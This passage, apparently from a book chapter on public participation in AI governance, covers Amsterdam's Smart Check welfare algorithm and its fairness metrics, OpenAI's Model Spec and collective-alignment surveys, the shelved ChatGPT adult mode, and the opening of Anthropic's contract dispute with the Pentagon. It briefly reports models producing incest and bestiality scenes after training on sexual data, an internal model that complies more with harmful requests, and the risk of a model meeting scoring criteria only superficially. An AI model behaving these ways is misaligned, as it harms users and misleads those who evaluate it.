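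Boston's parents stopped the new school timetable without a law like Oakland's, but they could sign petitions and fill public meetings. Parents under investigation for neglect have good reason to avoid publicity, and the ACLU's audit notes that many affected families may not know the tool exists. Such a law would therefore matter more to them than to Boston's parents. Allegheny could, for example, require elected officials to approve each new version of the tool after hearing from a panel that includes parents who have been investigated. The panel would still have to weigh missed neglect against needless investigations, but the investigating agency would no longer make that judgement alone.

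## Amsterdam's welfare check, a consulted and tested system that was cancelled

Before using an algorithm to check welfare applications, Amsterdam consulted an existing panel that included benefit recipients. The panel advised the city to stop the project. The city changed the algorithm, tested it for bias and tried it on real applications in 2023, then cancelled it for reasons that only partly matched the panel's.

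### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that, according to a city adviser, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. But missing an error can also hurt the applicant, because the city may later demand its money back.

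In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to have good reason for a larger share of its investigations. One internal document projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. In that case, the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children.

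The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. The final version used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official description of the system, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

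### The advice to stop

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, and in March 2022, after two more meetings, it advised the city to end the project. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and in its letter it estimated that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

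The city removed age and other variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. In its account, the city says citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the development. The council did change the model, but it had advised the city on whether to build Smart Check, and the city used that advice to decide how to build it. Pandey and Saxena think agencies absorb participation in a similar way, except that Amsterdam recorded and published the demand to stop.

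Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that everyone had been against it. If they are right, no redesign would have won the council's consent, and the city could only stop the project or overrule the council.

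Elected politicians had little say either. The city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports that evaluations of participation in Amsterdam's AI policies also found that it often came late and served mainly to consult people or to legitimise decisions.

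### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model on recent applications. Staff investigated the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the results for different groups. The table compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

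| Measure | Moral question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | Does the city suspect one group more? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | Is a flag equally reliable for both groups? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | How heavily do needless investigations fall on each group? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
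| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | Does a person who has done nothing wrong run the same risk? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, and 137 of those flags (39.6 per cent) were wrong. Those 137 people were 25.86 per cent of the Dutch applicants with sound applications, so about 530 applications were sound and 470 were faulty, meaning that staff judged them worth investigating. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. About 403 had sound applications and 597 had faulty ones.

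The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The model missed about 56 per cent of Dutch applicants with faulty applications, compared with 41 per cent of non-Dutch applicants with faulty applications.

The city chose to equalise across groups the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it believed that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal part of this burden. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. City staff had reasoned similarly in an earlier bias analysis described on openresearch.amsterdam. They used a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a measure, and wanted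 one based on errors because investigations are a burden and should happen only when necessary.

This is a good reason to count wrongful investigations, but a less convincing reason to divide them by all applicants. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to the Dutch 13.7 per cent. Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 137 would then have been wrongly flagged, all of them among the 403 with sound applications. Each of those 403 would have run a 34 per cent risk of a wrongful flag, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant with a sound application, and could still have complained of unequal treatment.

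The right measure also depends on what happens after someone is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that for a screening test that leads to a second look, it may matter most that the test misses the same share of cases in each group, while for a decision to detain someone, it matters more that innocent people in each group face the same risk. Smart Check was formally a screening test, but the second look could include searching someone's bank records. The Participation Council's members would probably have placed it closer to detention than the city's data scientists did.

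### Why some measures cannot be equal together

A dispute over a program used in American courts had already shown that such measures can conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the difference in errors followed from this equal reliability because the two groups had reoffended at different rates, 51 per cent for black defendants in the data and 39 per cent for white defendants.

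Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the group's base rate, which in Amsterdam is the share of applications that are faulty. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound applications that the model flags, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of faulty applications that it misses, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the model makes no errors.

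Amsterdam's base rates of faulty applications, rounded, were 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound applications and missed 40 per cent of faulty ones in both groups. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 282 rightly and 159 wrongly, so 36 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 360 rightly and 120 wrongly, so 25 per cent would be wrong. People with the same kind of application would be equally likely to be flagged in either group, but the flags would be less reliable for Dutch applicants.

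*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for risk scores. The first requirement is that scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance in each group. The second is that people with the same true outcome get the same average score whichever group they belong to. Scores can meet both requirements only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a city cannot escape the conflict by going back to human caseworkers.

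The theorem rules out closing all of the gaps completely, but it allows them to narrow together. Suppose the city had improved the model for Dutch applicants, so that it flagged 450 of every 1,000, 295 rightly and 155 wrongly, and had left the non-Dutch results unchanged. The groups would have moved closer together on all four measures in the table, and on the share of faulty applications missed. Lighthouse therefore overstates the result when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

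Some measures can be exactly equal across groups even when base rates differ. A model that flagged 300 of every 1,000 people in each group, 100 of them wrongly, would satisfy the first three measures in the table. It would fail the fourth because, among applicants with sound applications, it would flag 19 per cent of the Dutch and 25 per cent of the non-Dutch.

Small gaps may also be acceptable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. With a small tolerance and a moderate difference in base rates, they found many possible models that roughly equalised both error rates and the reliability of a flag, and experiments on five real datasets supported this. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' earlier proof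 that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because base rates can differ more when the tolerance is larger. But somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and a person under investigation may not accept the same gap as the city.

### Whether to trust the records

The choice of measure also depends on why the base rates differ. An official who trusts the investigators' judgements will conclude that non-Dutch applications really contain more errors, perhaps because the forms are harder in a second language. On this view, fairness means treating people with similar records alike. If the city forced the model to flag both groups equally often, it would investigate some people and spare others because of their nationality.

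A critic may instead believe that investigators judged migrants more harshly and that the groups make mistakes equally often. If so, the records are distorted, and a model that treats similar records alike will repeat the distortion. On this view, a fair model flags similar shares of each group, even if the records show different rates of mistakes.

These beliefs require different mechanisms, and no single algorithm can be fair under both. More accurate arithmetic will not show which belief is right, because every figure in the table depends on somebody's judgement that an application was faulty. Even the incompatibility result depends on the recorded base rates. If the true rates are equal, the measures need not conflict in principle, but the city would have no reliable records to check this against.

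Amsterdam did not openly choose between these beliefs. It corrected the training data, as if it distrusted the old investigations, but judged the result by whether its own staff considered each flag justified. That is reasonable if the new checks were fairer than the old investigations, but the city admitted that the labels it used were open to subjective interpretation.

### Reweighting the data

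The first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and it was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested the caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They reduced the weight of faulty non-Western cases and sound Western ones, and increased the weight of sound non-Western cases and faulty Western ones. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western cases were faulty and 40 were sound, each faulty case could count as five-sixths of a case and each sound one as one and a quarter. Both groups would then add up to 50, and the model would no longer learn that such applicants are usually at fault.

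In testing, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the reliability of their flags grew substantially, a trade-off the city had accepted when it chose its measure. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. The city told the reporters that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

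Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem. He argued that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a related result: if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail some other test. The theorem does not imply that the remaining difference matters morally, and the paper also shows that approximate fairness is possible. But the theorem does mean that the city could not prove the model fair by adding more tests, and had to argue for the ones it chose.

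### Two accounts of the pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse gives June to August 2023, the city's research platform April to August, and the Algorithm Register April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The city and Lighthouse also disagree about how well the model worked. According to the city, it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also tended to flag these groups wrongly. Lighthouse's summary, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, calls the model "both biased and ineffective".

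The accounts of wrongful investigations are hard to reconcile. If the city had gone from 100 investigations to 130, with half of them justified each time, the number of needless ones would have risen from 50 to 65. The city may have used a different baseline, but its summary gives no figures. Lighthouse's version is better supported because Lighthouse used counts from the city and published its data, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. How the trial was run is also unclear. The Pulitzer Center's story describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse's methodology states that the model replaced the old process entirely, which left the city with no direct comparison.

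The accounts of bias conflict less than they seem to, because a gap measured in one summer's applications is compatible with the city's view that it could not tell whether the model discriminated. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six, even if the model treated men and women identically. The real numbers may have been more conclusive.

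In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. After a presentation of the evaluation and a technical session, the city council agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further. *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's end to the autumn of 2024, but the city and Lighthouse's own methodology both date the announcement to November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

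### What better tests could have settled

Some of the pilot's problems had technical fixes. More than half of the cases in the training data were faulty, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, so it is not surprising that the model flagged too many. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. A longer trial, with caseworkers independently judging the same applications, would have shown more clearly whether the model was better than they were and whether the reversed bias was real. If staff had also investigated a random sample of unflagged applications, they would have learned how many errors the model missed. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months for such work.

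But the Participation Council had objected to the project before any of these results existed. Its complaint about personal data would have applied even to a perfectly calibrated model, because the city would still have profiled every applicant to find the few whose claims were fraudulent. De Zwart questioned whether it was legitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, and in early November 2023 he advised the city to stop. He thought the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Better results could have shown that it was, but he thought the risk itself was inevitable.

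Under the existing process, applicants already suffer from needless investigations, and from debts when staff overlook a mistake. A model that reduced both would have served many of the people the council represented, and better results would have strengthened the city's argument for it. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. But she and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients instead, and bias tests do not compare a fairer algorithm with those alternatives.

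The computer scientist Hilde Weerts has since examined the limits of such tests in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concluded that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government should perhaps stop using algorithms altogether for purposes such as fraud detection. Weerts partly agrees, but believes a careful team could succeed in some cases. She also asks whether using algorithms properly would cost more than preventing fraud in other ways.

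The Participation Council got the outcome it had asked for, but the city had not accepted its main argument. Groot Wassink cancelled Smart Check because it might have been biased, so a later team could reasonably conclude that a model with better test results would be welcome. IJmker complained that the city had never decided, as a matter of policy, when profiling is justified or what counts as bias. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision", since it returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

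De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would probably need much of the same personal data, and it would also make mistakes, but someone it wrongly selected might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

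## ChatGPT, public surveys of model behaviour and the dispute over erotica

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is an extreme case of the generality and diversity that LaCroix expects to make agreement harder. It answers questions about homework, politics, sex and grief for hundreds of millions of people who will never meet. They all get the same default behaviour unless they ask for something else. Amsterdam's algorithm, by contrast, did one job in one city, and benefit recipients had a council that could meet officials and object.

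Personal settings can remove a conflict when one person's choice does not affect anyone else, as when a novelist asks the chatbot to swear and a teacher asks it not to. They help much less when the choice affects other people, or when the company cannot tell which setting a person should have. The dispute over erotica was largely about whether OpenAI could tell adults from children.

### The Model Spec

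OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long document describing how the company intends its models to behave, lists three goals: giving users and developers useful models, preventing serious harm, and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. The third goal is in the developer's interest, and few users would list it among their values.

Because these goals can conflict, every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two instructions clash.

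| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Refuse to help build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it between products and users | Different rules depending on a user's age |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the models | Discuss only the products in our shop |
| User | The person in the conversation | Make fun of me |
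| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

This order determines whose instruction wins, but OpenAI still has to judge how much freedom is worth how much harm each time it writes a rule and assigns it a level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that more intelligent models would not remove the need for such judgements, because intelligence alone does not show which trade-offs to make. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Users can send feedback but have no vote. The same post reports that "real consensus is often possible" among colleagues once they write the trade-offs down precisely.

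### Earlier attempts to consult the public

Other projects had already let outsiders help write such rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI should behave. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a small model on it. About half of the content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. Statements were included only if people in different opinion groups supported them, so the questions that divided participants most were the least likely to be answered.

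*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an attempt to record more of people's reasoning. In its method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as one from a girl considering an abortion, and writes down the value behind the participant's advice. Other participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. These judgements form a graph whose arrows point towards the values that participants consider wiser in that situation. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if it did not favour their own value. The method requires people to accept that one value can be wiser than another, and someone with firm religious views on abortion may not accept that a stranger's value is wiser than their own.

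### A survey of 1,000 people

In August 2025 OpenAI compared its own rules, the Model Spec, with public opinion. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. Every request came with four possible answers. A model wrote three of them to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices. The researchers did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

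The researchers then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers using only the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is hard to interpret as public approval of the Spec. Developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so where the Spec was vague, the model may have relied on what people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this and gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could use to justify different rankings. The choice of requests probably lowered the figure, since people should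 agree less about contested requests than about ordinary ones. An average of 80 per cent can also combine near-unanimity on most subjects with a deep split on a few, which is roughly what the researchers found.

### Which proposals OpenAI adopted

The researchers tried two ways of turning rankings into rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording for the Spec, and kept the wording that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, such as that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicide. But no researcher could read the answers of a million people. OpenAI did not show the participants the final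 proposals, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, which fitted the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle, and was less willing to change rules with higher authority. One of the clarifications it adopted was about political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, the Spec had allowed "general" persuasive content. The new wording allowed content for a broad or unspecified audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

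OpenAI turned down the participants' preferences in two areas. Many wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI said this matched its intentions but needed more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions and adds that the company kept the final say.

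OpenAI had a fair reason for not treating the rankings as votes. The survey showed people only single answers, and approving of one letter written to persuade one group of voters does not mean approving of ten million such letters. Still, the public could change the wording of the Spec more easily than its policy. Amsterdam's Participation Council had much the same experience.

### CoVal and the reasons behind a ranking

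A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why, so the survey also collected people's criteria for a good answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria as a dataset in *CoVal*. After ranking the four answers, participants saw six ready-made criteria for that request and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own. The researchers used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant entries, which left 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

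CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps all of these criteria, about 15 for each request, even when they contradict each other. It scores an answer as follows:

score = Σ (average rating × *n*^(1/4)) ÷ highest achievable score.

The sum runs over the criteria that the answer satisfies, and *n* is the number of people who rated each one. The fourth root gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants added, so one person with a strong view could count for as much as 16 people with moderate views. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, and a criterion that one participant adds and rates 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10 points.

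The core version keeps at most four criteria for each request. Language models, with human review, merged similar criteria and selected the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other. An answer's core score is the share of these criteria that it satisfies.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage between one man and several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants wanted the answer limited to economics, with no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Others wanted relevant Islamic context, and others wanted the chatbot to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. No answer could satisfy all of them. The core version requires a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, economic advantages with citations, a mention of the effects on gender equality, and simple analogies. It leaves out the Islamic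 context and the demand to stick to the question. Someone who made that demand would object to the mention of gender equality.

The four surviving criteria fit together partly because the procedure threw out the ones that did not. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they published the full version so that others could examine the disagreements. The danger is that a developer might look only at the core version, which is easier to train on because it gives a consistent target, and not know that people had disagreed about Senegal.

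Even the core criteria can conflict for a particular user. In another request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core version, the chatbot should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would not consider that affirmation neutral. In the researchers' scoring, GPT-5 Thinking met both criteria, although its answer offered one script for affirming families and another for religious ones. This was probably a sensible compromise, but not quite what the criteria required.

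### How well the criteria predict people's choices

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey, to rank answers to 140 of the requests. Each request had three answers: the original favourite, a rewrite that worked in some of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to make the answer clearer and more helpful. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores predicted the participants' combined ranking much better, matching it on 75 per cent of pairs with the full version and 76 per cent with the core.

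The gap between these results comes largely from averaging. If 60 per cent of people prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pair, the score matches 60 per cent of individual choices but always matches the crowd's order, because the majority determines that order. A developer could therefore always follow the majority and still disappoint four people in ten on every question.

The near-equal results for the two versions suggest that discarding the conflicting criteria barely reduced accuracy. But this test could hardly have detected the loss of the minority's preferences, because the crowd's order already averages them away. The dataset might have shown more if the researchers had reported how well each version predicted the choices of people who disagreed with the majority. They do recommend reporting results for subgroups when opinion is split.

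They also scored five models from the GPT-5 family. All scored above half, which on the core version means they typically met about two of the four criteria. An internal model that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating a high score as the goal, since a model could learn to meet the criteria only superficially and would inherit the biases of a fairly small group.

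### The plan for an adult mode

OpenAI had considered allowing erotica long before the survey. The first version of its Model Spec, in May 2024, said the company was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts", and a February 2025 revision permitted it in some settings, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. In August the company in effect told survey participants that it agreed with them but was not ready to allow erotica.

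On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, Fortune). The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had not warned his staff, and that he had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue (summarised in The Decoder, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*).

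Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced a panel of outside experts. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. In an earlier announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI had said that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the eight members on the adult mode, and they reportedly opposed it unanimously. They thought that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

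Employees raised some of the same concerns. They worried about compulsive use, conversations that grew steadily more extreme, and chatbots replacing relationships with people. The company planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video.

The plan depended on the age check. OpenAI estimates users' ages with software, which at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million children and teenagers. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof. Both statements may be true, but an error rate that is normal for the industry can still be too high for keeping minors away from erotica. Reports published after the plan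 collapsed also mention an error rate of about 10 per cent, which seems to refer to users of all ages.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying that other improvements mattered to more users and that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely.

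The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the reasons given in that report. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content and found this hard to reverse safely. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees could not see how the work served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

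The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. This is plausible, because OpenAI had carried on after the council objected two months earlier. But the accounts of what happened inside the company come from unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers, and the technical failures might have stopped the launch anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists these pressures without ranking them.

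The opponents agreed on the outcome for different reasons, as Van de Poel describes for design requirements. This kind of agreement is fragile. The investors might change their minds if a competitor made large profits from erotic chatbots or if the age check improved. The council would still worry about emotional dependence, which can affect adults too, but it could only advise.

OpenAI had still set no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, the company had turned to younger users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, explains that users estimated to be under 18 are automatically placed in a separate version with stronger protections. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested that version in October and found that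 its protections did not work as promised, according to Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) in Futurism. Even when the software estimates a user's age correctly, then, the chatbot may not be suitable for that user.

### What the survey could have told the company

The survey accurately showed that many people wanted the chatbot to write erotica. One of its sample requests, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants who ranked the answers were judging whether an adult should be able to get a story. The council was worried about a lonely person who returns every night to a chatbot that flirts, and about a fifteen-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult. Someone could easily support the novella and share both worries. OpenAI lists among the survey's limitations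 that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Boston's earlier consultation had a similar limitation.

A survey could have included the trade-off in its question. Suppose a lenient age check admits 12 million minors a week and asks almost no adults for identification, while a strict one admits 2 million minors but makes a fifth of adults upload an identity document. Participants could choose among these versions, others with different numbers, and no adult mode at all. Their choices would show roughly how much inconvenience and lost privacy they thought adults should bear to keep one more child out, an exchange rate like the one behind the hospital's cut-off. Many people would probably reject any version that exposed children. OpenAI would then have known that they regarded the protection of minors as a constraint, and that a modest improvement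 in the age check would not change their minds.

The written criteria in CoVal might also have revealed some of this, since the requests covered the Spec's rule on erotica. Readers would have needed the full version, because a core list can't include both "write the scene vividly" and "refuse" in response to a request for an explicit story. The core would therefore present one camp's wishes as everybody's. Neither version addressed whether OpenAI should offer an adult mode, since the criteria concern what makes a good reply to one request.

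An opinion poll could not have settled some of the questions that decided the matter. Whether erotic chats make people dependent is a factual question, and the council's experts were better placed to judge it than a thousand members of the public, although they too were predicting rather than reporting measured effects. Participants also could not have known that the models would be so hard to train.

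Altman's remark about the moral police raises the question of who has the authority to decide, which better survey questions would not have settled either. He has a point about adults, since a ban imposes one view on all of them, whereas an optional mode lets each decide. But parents would not see minors who got past the age check as having made that choice for themselves. OpenAI would have made it for them by deciding how many errors to tolerate, and it was not elected to set that number any more than to police morals. A survey could have measured how many errors people would accept, but the company would still have been free to ignore the result.

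## Claude and the Pentagon, a dispute over permitted uses

OpenAI could overrule the public on erotica because nobody outside the company could compel it to do otherwise, whereas Anthropic had a customer that could at least try. In early 2026, Anthropic argued with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, over whether the military could use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. Both sides were open about what they wanted but failed to agree, and the department labelled Anthropic a risk to national security.

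### Two exclusions in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests mostly on undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and raised no security concern about the exclusions.

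These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A developer can express its values through training and a contract, but after delivery it depends on the deployer to honor the contract's terms.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, from December until early March. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. The same month Amodei published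 an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

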